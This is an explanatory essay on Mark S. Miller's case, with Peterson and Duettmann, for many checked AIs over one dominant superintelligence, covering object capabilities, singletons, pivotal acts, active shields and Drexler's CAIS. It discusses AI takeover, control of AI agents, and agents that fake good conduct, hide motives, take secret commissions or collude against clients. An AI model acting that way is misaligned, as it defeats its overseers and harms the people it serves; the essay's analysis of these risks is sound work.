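# Mark S. Miller's case against a single dominant superintelligence

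## Miller, his co-authors and the strategies they oppose

Mark S. Miller is a computer scientist who studies how programs can cooperate safely when they have no reason to trust one another. With Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful new technologies, he has extended this work to superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any individual human at most intellectual tasks. The three argue that the greatest danger is one AI, or one group of people with an AI, gaining power that nobody else can check, which would be dangerous even if the winner meant well. They would prefer many AIs, controlled by many different people, with each AI limited by the others.

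This puts them at odds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to make superintelligence a serious concern. Both have treated a single dominant AI as the case to plan for, and much of their work is about how to give such an AI the right goals. Miller and his co-authors accept a surprising amount of that picture and disagree mainly about what to do.

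### Miller's work before AI risk

In 1988 Miller and K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, published several papers, including *Markets and Computation* and *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*. They proposed that programs buy and sell resources such as processor time and storage, so that prices, rather than a central scheduler, would determine which programs get them. They called this agoric computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes AI as a range of bounded services, is close to Miller's own thinking.

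Miller was also an architect of Xanadu, an early hypertext system, and the main designer of E, a programming language for software that runs across many machines whose owners may not trust each other. His conference biography adds that he was an early cypherpunk, one of the programmers who saw cryptography as a protection for individual liberty. At Google he worked on Caja, a project for running untrusted web code safely. In a talk at Brown University's 40th IPP Symposium, he demonstrated CapDesk, a prototype of a desktop on which viruses could do no harm. He joined the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript, the main language of web pages. JavaScript's "promises" (placeholders for results that have not arrived yet) owe much to E, according to *Mark S. Miller keynoting at ActivityPub Conf 2019*. Miller then founded Agoric, a company that works on smart contracts (programs that carry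 out an agreement automatically), and is its chief scientist.

This work is mostly security engineering, with a good deal of market economics and very little AI research. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), opens with the worry behind most of it, which is that programs different people wrote separately may damage one another in unforeseen ways when they are combined to cooperate.

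Miller's co-authors have different backgrounds from his. Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1987 and has written for general readers on nanotechnology, longevity and computer security. Duettmann, the institute's president and CEO, has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy with a focus on AI safety, according to the institute.

### Object capabilities and least authority

Most operating systems give a program far more power than it needs. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire as an example. It needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game to a file the player picks, but on an ordinary computer it can do anything the player can. It could search the player's email for interesting items and sell them without breaking any of the system's rules.

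A smaller example shows where the excess comes from. Unix systems offer two ways to copy one file into another. With the command `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes two names to the copying program, cp. A name is only a string of letters, so cp has to find and open the files itself, and since the user might type any name at all, cp must be able to open anything the user can open. Someone who wanted to copy one file has lent out the whole disk. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files first and hands the program cat two open channels, one to read from and one to write to. Cat needs nothing else. (Current systems give it the user's full powers anyway, but it could do the job without them.)

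An open channel of this sort works as a capability, which both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Programs in an object-capability system can reach one another only through capabilities. Miller and Shapiro trace this design to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, and they summarize its rule for forming new connections as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose a program called Alice holds capabilities to two others, Bob and Carol. Bob cannot reach Carol until Alice sends Bob a message containing the capability to Carol. If no chain of capabilities links Bob's part of the system to Carol's, no program can introduce them, and they stay separated however clever Bob's code is.

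Under the principle of least authority, a designer gives each program only the powers its task requires. "Authority" here is broader than permission. Bob may have no permission to read a password file, but if Alice does and sends him copies, he has the authority to read it. The designer therefore has to work out what each program can bring about through others, as well as what it can access directly. This becomes harder when some of the others are people. By this definition, an AI with no network connection has a good deal of authority if its operator does whatever it suggests.

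Miller and Shapiro state one large limit of the model. It covers only what programs do through the system's official channels, not covert and side channels, which leak information through such things as timing or hardware behaviour. It also assumes that the underlying layer, which enforces the rules, works.

Engineers who do this kind of work for years learn to assume that Solitaire might be untrustworthy. They work out what it could do in that case and limit that as much as they can, instead of trying to establish whether it can be trusted.

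Peterson, Miller and Duettmann apply the habit directly to AI in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They list six techniques that anyone making a request can use to keep the agent carrying it out acting as intended: granting least authority, selecting the agent, inspecting its internals, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. They say the combination does not depend on how intelligent the agent is. That is most plausible for a formally proven barrier, which holds regardless of the agent's intelligence. It is less plausible for rewards and reputation, since a clever enough agent may learn to fake good conduct. They concede something close to this in the AI chapter of their later book, *Gaming the Future* (2022). In that chapter, *Welcome New Players*, they write that much of the stability of human society rests on people being rather bad at hiding their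 motives, and that artificial agents may not share that weakness.

### The strategies at issue

In the 2017 paper, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means AI that exceeds humans in all intellectual tasks. Other writers often use the term for AI that only equals humans.

Takeoff usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, AI improves gradually, and many systems, controlled by many different parties, advance together. In a hard takeoff, the jump is sudden, and the first system to make it takes strategic control of the world and pursues whatever goal it has. Peterson and colleagues take both scenarios from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and they agree with him that the slow one would be safer and the hard one is more likely. This concession makes a decentralized strategy much harder to defend than if they had assumed a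 slow takeoff.

Bostrom calls the possible result a "singleton", a term that covers much more than what Miller fears. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine might be a singleton, but so might a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Even a moral code could qualify if it were universal, self-enforcing and prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since it could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

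Bostrom finds a singleton attractive because it could solve coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that a world of independent powers may fail to solve. He acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, whereas a single bad state can be overtaken or invaded by others, which can also take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also thought that wide use of cryptography might make the strongly centralized kinds harder to form, which cypherpunks would more or less hope for.

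*Gaming the Future* opposes a narrower kind of singleton, which it calls an AGI singleton, an AGI that displaces human civilization and dominates the world. The difference matters because one of the proposals by Miller and his co-authors might itself count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. The 2017 paper describes a defence against nanotechnology weapons in which a network of systems watch one another and together hold "an effective monopoly of force", which they use to enforce rules of voluntary conduct. This looks much like Bostrom's self-enforcing code. One could argue that rules which mostly forbid aggression do not meet his definition because they do not steer the world towards any goal, but Bostrom does not say exactly how much steering a singleton requires.

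Yudkowsky's proposals have changed over the years. In 2004, under the name "coherent extrapolated volition", he described an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more quickly, had become the sort of people they hope to be, and had spent longer maturing together. This AI would have to work out for itself what is good for everyone and then bring it about.

By 2016 he was also writing about a more modest goal, a "task AI" that carries out particular tasks people set for it rather than acting as sovereign over the future. He still called this "insanely difficult", and Peterson and colleagues, who quote the phrase, agree. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, he asks only for an AI that can carry out some pivotal feat of engineering beyond human ability without killing practically everyone, and no longer for one with perfect goals or exact human values.

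Yudkowsky defined the technical term "pivotal act" as an act that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. LessWrong, the forum he founded, keeps the definition as a reference entry. "Pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. The entry illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and cards are dealt until an ace appears. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

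One example in the entry is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the scans at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can do centuries of work on AI safety while little time passes outside. A blunter example is building self-replicating nanomachines to melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. The wiki page *Pivotal act* traces this example to Yudkowsky's dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

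The second example is closer to what people usually mean by a pivotal act: an aligned AI lets its makers stop anyone else from building a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky argues that once enough groups hold AGI code that would destroy the world if someone turned it up, someone will do so, perhaps within three months or perhaps within two years. He knows of nothing humans could do unaided to prevent this, so he concludes that the act has to come from an AI. The task AI matters because it might be the least dangerous AI that could do this.

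A group that melted the world's GPUs and then stood down would not be a singleton, since it would not govern taxes or territory. But it would have overruled every government on Earth during the operation, and Miller and his co-authors do not want anyone to hold that kind of power. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a position between the two camps. It accepts the goal but looks for a distributed way of reaching it, in which no single institution carries out the decisive act. Its author considers this safer for relations between laboratories and militaries, but admits that the coordination would be very difficult.

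### The main texts

Miller set out his position over about eight years, mostly with his co-authors and always in or around the Foresight Institute.

- *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) is a conference paper for a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk at UCLA. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann offer a range of options in it, not one finished strategy, and treat trustworthy computer security as a precondition for all of them. Yudkowsky is among the people they thank for comments.
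- *Gaming the Future* (2022) is the book-length version, by the same three. They put it online as a "living book", with a weekly reading club and, according to their invitation to the *Gaming the Future Book Club*, bounties for answers to questions in the chapters. Foresight Institute's page for the printed edition gives its subject as three questions: how civilization can cooperate better, how it can defend itself better, and how it can do both once AI arrives.
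- *Paperclips and Pyramids: Misdiagnosing AI Risks* is a talk by Miller alone, which Foresight Institute released as a podcast. The paperclips come from Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that converts the solar system into paperclips because someone told it to make them. Miller finds unchecked power the more pressing concern.
- The revised *Gaming the Future* is a much simplified version in seven chapters, which Duettmann (2024) published on LessWrong as a series dated 25 October 2024. Her acknowledgements credit Miller, working with Drexler, with the key ideas of "Paretotopia", a future that people reach through changes that benefit some and harm nobody.
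- Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, published in September 2025, is a four-hour debate with Peterson as moderator. Its subtitle is "Similar premises, opposite conclusions".

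## Why Miller thinks one dominant power is the greatest danger

Across these texts, Miller and his co-authors give about six reasons to fear a single dominant power. Some apply only to an AI that rules the world, while others apply to any ruler, human or machine. The reasons vary considerably in strength.

### Civilization as a superintelligence

Peterson and colleagues think people have long lived inside a superintelligence, though most writers treat it as something yet to arrive. They borrow a thought experiment that Miller and Drexler published in 1988, in which an experimenter puts something in a box, passes in problems and rewards for solving them through a window, and sees what comes out. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A person solves many more problems, and an industrial civilization solves vastly more than a person. If intelligence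 is the ability to solve problems that others pose, civilization has far more of it than any individual, and machines already supply some of it.

From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Civilization has no utility function, meaning no single scale on which it ranks outcomes and which it tries to maximize. It does have a "tropism", a tendency to grow in certain directions.
2. People enter a voluntary exchange only if they expect to gain. Voluntary exchange therefore tends to bring about Pareto-preferred changes, which make at least one party better off and none worse off.
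3. Over time, voluntary dealings have been gaining ground on coerced ones. (The authors rely on Steven Pinker's work on the decline of violence for this.)
4. Nobody is likely to design a utility function that would serve people better, and the world probably wouldn't adopt one anyway.

They conclude that people should strengthen civilization and bring AIs into it, instead of building one AI to replace it.

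The inference from voluntary exchange to Pareto-preferred change is shaky. Two firms can make a trade that benefits both and poisons a river that belongs to neither. The people downstream are worse off, and nobody needed their consent. The authors allow for this by saying that civilization moves in good directions "imperfectly", but courts and pollution laws do much of the correcting, and they work by coercion.

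Animals are a harder case. The AI chapter of Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* describes "atrocities" against animals and attributes them to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. Yet the people who buy and sell meat all do so voluntarily. A civilization can evidently prosper through exchange while treating those who can't take part very badly, and humans might one day be unable to take part. The chapter's answer is that humans, unlike animals, have a chance to set boundaries in advance with the minds they create.

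Peterson and colleagues concede part of this. They write that civilization serves people only while people have skills or capital to offer, and they expect human skills to have little or no economic value after AGI. They propose giving everyone alive a share of the unclaimed resources of space. The later book relies more on comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specializing and trading. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to stay alive.

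In Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), Miller describes large institutions as superintelligences with minds unlike human ones, and says that until a few centuries ago they were mostly "tools of terrible oppression". He credits the improvement to inventions such as democracy, the separation of powers, individual rights, auditing and double-entry bookkeeping, all of which divide power and then let the parts work together under rules. This view fits poorly with the 2017 paper's confidence in norms that evolved over thousands of years. It probably makes for a better argument, though a narrower one, since it calls for protecting divided power, a recent human invention, rather than civilization as such.

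Even the recent record is limited evidence about AI, because the institutions in it are made up of people. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, another chapter of the book, points out that human enforcers can refuse an illegitimate order, but automated enforcers won't be able to unless someone builds in that ability.

### "Who should rule?"

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theory since Plato had been stuck on a bad question, who should rule. In a later essay, The Economist's *From the archives*, he says Marx still asked it, with workers and capitalists as the candidates, and that even the anarchists failed to escape it. In a passage that *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'* quotes, he proposes asking instead how to build institutions that keep even incompetent or dishonest rulers from doing too much harm.

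Peterson and colleagues accuse Bostrom and Yudkowsky of returning to Plato's question. They say the two want to build the perfect dictator, where earlier thinkers hoped to find one, and that the result is at best a benevolent dictatorship. Miller calls Bostrom's picture "very totalitarian", though he adds that he is exaggerating for clarity and describing his own reaction. The underlying reasoning is that people can't reliably identify a ruler who is good and will stay good, so safety depends on limiting what any ruler can do. Nobody could limit an AI that dominates the world, so nobody should build one, whatever goals its makers have in mind.

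A good king may be succeeded by a bad one, and elected leaders can change in office, whereas an AI's makers would shape its goals and might be able to inspect them. If they could confirm that the goals were right and would never change, much of Popper's worry would go away. But nobody knows how to confirm that for a superintelligence, and if nobody could remove it from power, a mistake in its goals would be permanent.

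Popper objects to unchecked power, though, and a single government can have checks. A world republic with elections and independent courts might satisfy him, even though Bostrom would count it as a singleton. Popper's argument therefore supports Miller's case against an AI dictator but gives little support to his case against other kinds of singleton.

### Moral philosophy with a deadline

If one AI is going to decide everyone's future, its designers have to settle what people want, or perhaps what they ought to want. Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem and describes the work as "philosophy with a deadline". Philosophers have disagreed about the question for thousands of years, and AGI may well arrive before they finish. Peterson and colleagues accept Bostrom's description and conclude that safety shouldn't depend on the answer, so they look for a way to avoid the problem.

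*Gaming the Future* adds that a means can become a goal in itself. Natural selection favoured caring for children as a means to survival, because parents who did so left more descendants, but parents now love their children for their own sake. AIs could also come to value their means as goals, and because their architectures and histories differ from those of humans, nobody can say which ones.

Decentralization needs less moral agreement but still needs some, so the argument that it avoids philosophy holds up only in a weaker form. Under a rule of voluntary interaction, somebody still has to decide what counts as coercion, who owns what at the start and whose consent matters. Sharing out space equally among everyone alive is also a judgement about fairness. But people with incompatible religions live under the same contract law every day, so agreeing on rules seems easier than agreeing on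 what is good.

It also leaves unsolved the separate problem of making an AI reliably do what anyone intends. A team that wants an AI for one narrow task has much less philosophy to do but still has to solve this whole engineering problem. (Peterson and colleagues reply that even a task AI requires "partial normative theories".) In a decentralized world, every owner of a powerful AI has the same problem. The authors say nobody need worry about AIs' goals in a voluntary multipolar world, because AIs could pursue them only by cooperating. That is true if the restraints hold for every AI, so the argument depends almost entirely on those restraints.

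### The danger before anyone takes over

The expectation of a takeover can do great harm even if the takeover never happens. Several countries have nuclear weapons. If one of their governments comes to believe that a rival, or a rival's AI, will soon be able to dominate the world for good, it has a reason to attack while it still can. The rival can work this out too, and may decide to attack first. Miller and his co-authors stress that this danger would exist even if AGI were impossible, because the belief alone is enough to create it. A plan that requires one party to become dominant could therefore start a war, however kind that party's AI would have been.

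This may be their best argument, because it needs no assumptions about what an AI would want. It applies as much to a well-meaning democracy that hopes to gain dominance first as to a tyrant. Miller and his co-authors treat it as a special case of how people with a stake in the present order ordinarily resist whatever threatens it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have much the same fear as Miller, but they think states could, with enough care, make a stable arrangement out of what he and his co-authors see as a cause of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that pushes ahead with a destabilizing AI project can expect its rivals to sabotage it, for instance by cyberattack, and so has less reason to try. They compare this with nuclear deterrence and deny that they are advocating attacks.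 They also distinguish their approach from calls to seize a monopoly through superintelligence and from proposals to melt the world's GPUs.

That depends heavily on what a frightened state can do short of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes deterrence among its promising strategies but warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This is awkward for Miller, given his career in computer security. If the leading laboratories ran on the secure systems he wants and still raced for dominance, their rivals would have fewer options between doing nothing and launching missiles.

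The first-strike argument has limits. It works best when one power approaches dominance slowly and visibly. A sudden takeoff might leave nobody time to attack, though the mere suspicion of a secret project could be enough to provoke a strike. States have also tolerated large losses of advantage before. The United States, for example, didn't attack the Soviet Union to prevent its first nuclear test in 1949. But losing a monopoly is much less serious than permanent subjection, so the precedent is only mildly reassuring. The plans that Miller and his co-authors propose also carry the risk of a first strike. If one side got an automated defence network working before the others, they might attack it, and Miller and his co-authors admit they have "no simple answer" to this.

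### A single point of failure

World government looks most attractive when technology is so cheap that a handful of people could kill nearly everyone, a danger called "small kills all". To prevent it, some authority would have to watch everyone who handles dangerous technology and step in quickly. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of a one-world government, argues that such a government would ease most of the large existential risks. The threat of nuclear war would fade, and governments could meet pandemics with one strategy instead of many. The exception is a stable tyranny with modern surveillance, which would itself be an existential risk.

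Miller and his co-authors think a single dominant power is the greatest danger because power attracts people who want it. The more power is on offer, the harder they compete and the less likely it is that all of them mean well. If good people win anyway, others will try to capture or blackmail them. Foresight Institute's chapter on physical threats uses Google as an example. Its employees took "Don't be evil" seriously, but they still gathered a dangerous amount of personal information in one place. Their good intentions didn't prevent a foreign state from hacking the company or the US government from demanding customers' data through national security letters.

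They also draw on the economist Robin Hanson, who worries that a world government could destroy itself through something like madness rather than malice. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. For a government to last a trillion years with moods that change every second, it needs about 10<sup>20</sup> safe moods in a row. As Bostrom also acknowledged, rival powers can replace one that fails, but a world government has no rivals.

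Hanson's point depends on the damage staying contained. Suppose, for illustration, that each power has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying itself each year. A lone world government would then have a nearly 10% chance of doing so within a century. With ten independent powers, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. That is still far better than a 10% risk of losing everything, provided the other nine survive. But if any one of the ten can destroy all the others too, decentralization has made the risk of losing everything more than six times as high.

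A reader raised a similar objection under Hanson's post, suggesting that fewer actors with world-ending arsenals might be safer. Hanson himself says that the suicide of a large enough power can also end civilization. Miller and his coauthors themselves use "small kills all" to describe a world in which damage spreads. They therefore need a defence against it that has no central ruler. Without one, the single-point-of-failure argument could favour a single dominant power.

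Hanson's later posts differ on how urgent the danger of a world government is. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he asks what stops lifeless matter from producing civilizations visible across space, and guesses that the largest obstacle still ahead is a stable world government that never lets anyone leave. But in *Beware Competent World Govt*, he calls such dangers far from immediate under existing forms of government, which seem unable to manage a whole world and probably wouldn't last if they tried. He worries more about a competent world government with bad goals. He has in mind futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies through betting markets, but a superintelligent AI could supply the competence just as well. His reassurance about existing forms of government therefore hardly applies to Miller's case of an AGI in charge.

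### Restraining the first AGI instead of aligning it

Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a hard takeoff is more likely than a slow one, so they need a plan for it. Bostrom's plan is to give the winning AGI the right top-level goal. They reply that anyone who can do this can evidently control what the AGI does, and could use that control to stop it from taking over. The makers could then turn the breakthrough into many non-coercive AIs, which different parties would deploy at the same time for their own purposes. Since no AI could dominate, most would serve their goals best by cooperating.

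About half of this is convincing. "Don't take over the world" is a much simpler instruction than "do what humanity would want if it were wiser", so a team that trusts itself to implement the complicated instruction has little reason to doubt that it can implement the simple one.

Spreading the technology makes it harder to keep AGI restrained. To shape the goals of one AGI, a team has to succeed with one system in its own laboratory. Once it has given the technology to thousands of owners, it no longer controls what they do with it, and some of them will want to remove the restraints. If the team tried to enforce the restraints everywhere, it would start to resemble the world power it had hoped to avoid.

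A hard takeoff makes this danger worse, because even a small lead can become overwhelming. If owners can improve their copies, the least cautious may get ahead of the rest. *Gaming the Future* says that a balance of power depends on conditions. If one party grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger, the shared expectation that parties will deal with each other voluntarily can break down. Miller wants every AI to be a "minority player" among others with different goals, which would be hardest to arrange in a hard takeoff.

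Miller thinks keeping the technology secret wouldn't solve the problem for long. In the fireside chat, he argues that open-source models are already outside most of the controls people discuss, so a lasting solution has to work even when dangerous ideas are public. If he is right, a team that aligns its own AGI perfectly will still have to deal with everyone else's. Yudkowsky also addresses this problem, with a pivotal act in which the first AI stops the others.

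### Madison's rule

Peterson and colleagues open their 2017 paper with James Madison's remark that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". They think the framers of the US Constitution faced a version of Bostrom's problem, because they had to design an institution far more capable than any individual and make it out of people who often wanted things that society as a whole did not. The framers gave officials limited powers, much as a security engineer would, and set the branches of government against one another, rather than trying to write down what was best for everyone and maximize it. This made government slower, but Peterson and colleagues think it was worth it.

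Miller and his co-authors say the Constitution kept most of its integrity for 150 years and much of it since. (Slavery was legal for more than seventy of those years, so protection from tyranny depended very much on who you were.) In the book, they admit that the division of powers no longer works as well as its designers intended, and that American safeguards against totalitarianism have proved weaker than people thought. They also concede that the framers could draw on long experience of human nature and politics, while there is less to go on with AI.

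The comparison is also difficult because the Constitution replaced a loose confederation with a stronger central government, and in the same passage Madison says a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. Someone who favoured a democratic world republic could quote him just as easily, but his argument does not support a ruler that nothing can constrain.

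Miller and his coauthors conclude that we should avoid the worst outcomes before seeking the best, a rule they call "depessimizing". The worst futures are so bad and so numerous that the differences among the tolerable ones hardly matter by comparison. For AI, that means accepting some friction and inefficiency, and perhaps giving up the best imaginable future, to lower the chance of a permanent tyranny. But the rule doesn't settle which terrible outcome is most likely, so someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone could follow it and favor more central control.

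## The decentralized alternative and Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Miller and his co-authors propose that the makers of the first AGI turn their breakthrough into many AIs with many owners. Whether that is safe depends largely on how much of the world's resources each AI controls. An AI with a small share needs other parties for most of what it wants done, and it can't beat them all in a fight. The AI chapter of Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* concludes that such an AI has an interest in upholding the rules that let it deal with the others.

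Whether an AI would gain from attacking everyone else depends heavily on its size. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its resources. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would have about a one in 10,000 chance of winning the other 99%, and would risk a secure 1% by trying. An AI with 60% would win about 69% of the time, so it might well think a war worthwhile. This assumes that everyone else fights back together. If an AI could attack its neighbours one at a time without the rest intervening, a much smaller one could gain from attacking.

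The scheme therefore needs ways to keep AIs honest in ordinary dealings, and a way to stop the violent ones.

### Six checks on an AI hired for a job

Economists call the party that makes a request the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent can be a person, such as a plumber, or an AI. Peterson and colleagues list six techniques for getting agents to do what the principal asked. They take the techniques from earlier work by Miller and Tulloh, and apply them both to people managing people and to programs managing programs.

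Suppose a bakery owner wants an AI to buy her flour for the coming year. She selects one with a good record at other bakeries. She has a specialist inspect its internals for problems such as an instruction to favour one mill. She limits its powers by giving it a $40,000 account and no access to the payroll. She explains that she wants fresh bread flour by the first of every month, not just cheap flour. She rewards the AI with a share of whatever it saves her. She monitors the effects by testing each delivery and publishing a rating for other bakers to see.

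None of these is enough alone. The good record may belong to an earlier version of the software, so she has reason to inspect the current one. Inspection can easily miss something in a large neural network, so she also wants limits that hold whatever is inside. The limits protect the payroll, but they don't stop the AI from spending the $40,000 at a mill that pays it a secret commission. Peterson and colleagues say much the same of computer security in general, which can miss harm that an agent profits from. A share of the savings gives the AI a reason to refuse the commission, if the share is worth more. But it also gives the AI a reason to buy stale flour, so she has to explain beforehand that freshness matters and test for it. Her tests catch bad flour only after she has paid for it, and at that point the cap on the account limits her loss.

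Explanation probably has the widest gaps. Contracts between people leave out most situations because covering them all would cost too much, so people rely on custom and shame for the rest. Foresight Institute's chapter says it will probably be difficult to build AIs that are deterred from wrongdoing in this way. Inspection might improve, though, since AIs with open source code could prove things about one another's behaviour that people can never prove about themselves.

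Overlapping safeguards also work only if they fail for different reasons. If the company that sells the AI also supplies the inspector and hosts the ratings, one dishonest company defeats half the safeguards at once. AIs that colluded against their clients could do the same.

### The active shield

These checks would not stop someone who builds a lethal virus at home without asking anyone for anything. For that case, Miller and his co-authors borrow Drexler's idea of an active shield, a defence system that detects and stops attacks made with advanced technology.

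Their version, in Foresight Institute's chapter on physical threats, begins with sensors that watch dangerous technologies and encrypt what they record. Software analyses the encrypted data, and no human sees any of it unless it meets a criterion that everyone agreed on beforehand. The chapter compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports explosives in a bag and nothing else about the contents. If the software detects an attack, robots act to stop it.

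William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, developed a partial precedent, a prototype called ThinThread that would decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency dropped it shortly before the September 11 attacks and eventually adopted a similar system without the protections.

The shield is "multipolar" because many parties run separate parts of it, and each part watches the others as well as the public. If one part attacks somebody, the rest together shut it down. This works better against violence than against spying, because the other watchers can see an unlawful attack, but a part that secretly leaks private data looks much like one that doesn't. The authors admit that they would have to find some way to inspect each part's inner workings.

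The shield may amount to a world government. It would need the supremacy that Bostrom gives a singleton, since it couldn't protect anyone if somebody could overthrow it. It is less clear whether it would also control such things as taxes and territory. It would collect no taxes, but it could have a large role in territory. Peterson and colleagues, who want to share out space among everyone alive, quote Drexler's remark that active shields could protect the new owners from aggression and theft. The shield would then be enforcing title to most of the universe. Bostrom even describes a possible singleton that acts only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", which would fit the shield.

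Miller and his co-authors admit to a "great fear" that an active shield "is itself a permanent military takeover". Their best answer is that cheap surveillance and robotic enforcement are coming anyway, so people can choose only between a system with internal controls and one without. In the system they propose, the parties would set the rules in advance and divide the judgement among themselves, so that no one could redirect the whole system. In *ITERATE THE GAME*, the last chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, they also ask whether they are locking in a future of their own design. They reply that doing nothing would also leave later generations with a set of rules, and probably a worse one.

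The shield is probably still a singleton by Bostrom's definition, which can include a code with nobody in charge. This matters less than it seems, because Miller objects to power that nobody can check. It is less clear whether the shield's checks would last. The nearest existing model that Peterson and colleagues offer is Ethereum, a network whose many computers jointly run programs that no single participant can alter. In 2016 hackers took about $60 million from one of these programs, and the participants switched in response to a new version of the network in which the theft had never happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent. A large enough majority had overridden rules that were supposed to bind everyone, and a majority of a shield's members could do the same with weapons.

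Getting there would also be difficult. The United States and China would have to give up considerable military power, and the authors concede that if either country could deploy a shield that respects privacy, it could also deploy an equally powerful one that doesn't.

### Superintelligence as a range of services

So far the plan assumes that the world will contain powerful AIs with goals of their own. Drexler doubts that anyone needs to build them. *Reframing Superintelligence* sets out his alternative model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which AI becomes superintelligent as a growing range of services. Each service delivers a limited result using limited time and resources.

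Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is still to take in one text and produce another, and it has nothing more to do once it finishes. A system can therefore have very broad knowledge without any plan for using it. Drexler thinks the same holds for much harder work, including engineering design and medical research.

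Drexler argues that AI progress could become extremely fast without any system ever altering itself. This differs from the usual story of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rewrites itself, becomes better at rewriting itself and soon surpasses everyone else. Drexler divides the work of improving AI into many smaller jobs, such as proposing a network design, tuning its settings and testing the result. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these as well, and each one it takes over speeds up the whole process. When Drexler wrote, programs were already searching for better network designs, though people still had to tell them where to search.

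The services are "comprehensive" because they include developing new services, so someone who wants an ability that no existing system has can order a system that provides it. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) wrote that comprehensiveness in CAIS plays the role that generality plays in AGI. He also called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It could be inaccurate as a description, if developers ignored it, and still be good advice.

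Drexler accepts that bad actors could use AI services, and that people could use them to build the kind of agent he thinks unnecessary. He sees no sharp boundary between services and such agents, and he expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then the world will have equally capable security systems, with surveillance for physical threats, so his proposal also needs something like the active shield.

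### What Miller and Drexler share, and where they differ

The resemblance comes from earlier work by Miller and Drexler. Their 1988 papers on agoric computing described programs that specialize and trade without a central planner. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is the source of the active shield and of the plan to share out space. Drexler also suggested there that AI systems can control AI systems, a line that both the 2017 paper and the later book quote.

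They also worked together on Paretotopia, which is based on changes that harm nobody. Drexler restates the case for it in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his recent essays that was online by January 2026. Suppose AI could make the world a thousand times richer, and each doubling of a country's wealth is worth the same amount to it (logarithmic utility). For a country that already holds half of everything, the growth is then worth ln 1000, or about 6.9, while raising its share from 50% to 90% is worth ln 1.8, or about 0.6. It would be foolish to risk the growth for the larger share. Drexler adds that this deals only with motives, because a country may still fear what its rival will do with the other half. The calculation also would not apply to an AI that simply wanted as much as possible of something.

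Miller and Drexler both reject putting one well-meaning AI in charge of the world, for similar reasons. Drexler writes that nobody could define human values in a way people would generally accept, that nobody would trust a system to optimize the world, and that an attempt to take control would probably provoke powerful opponents to act first.

Drexler's central claim is about how AI is built, while Miller's is about who holds power. One company could run ten thousand AI agents, each with a narrow task, a budget and a deadline, while rival systems check their work and human executives choose among the plans. Drexler would have few objections to this design. But if those agents did most of the world's research and designed most of its weapons, the executives would have the kind of power Miller fears, and they would have more of it if the agents obeyed more reliably. Forethought's *Preparing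 for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence as a challenge in its own right.

Miller and his co-authors could accept a world in which ten thousand owners each had one AI with open-ended goals, provided that no AI was big enough to dominate and all of them had to cooperate to achieve their goals. Drexler, by contrast, thinks nobody needs an AI with open-ended goals.

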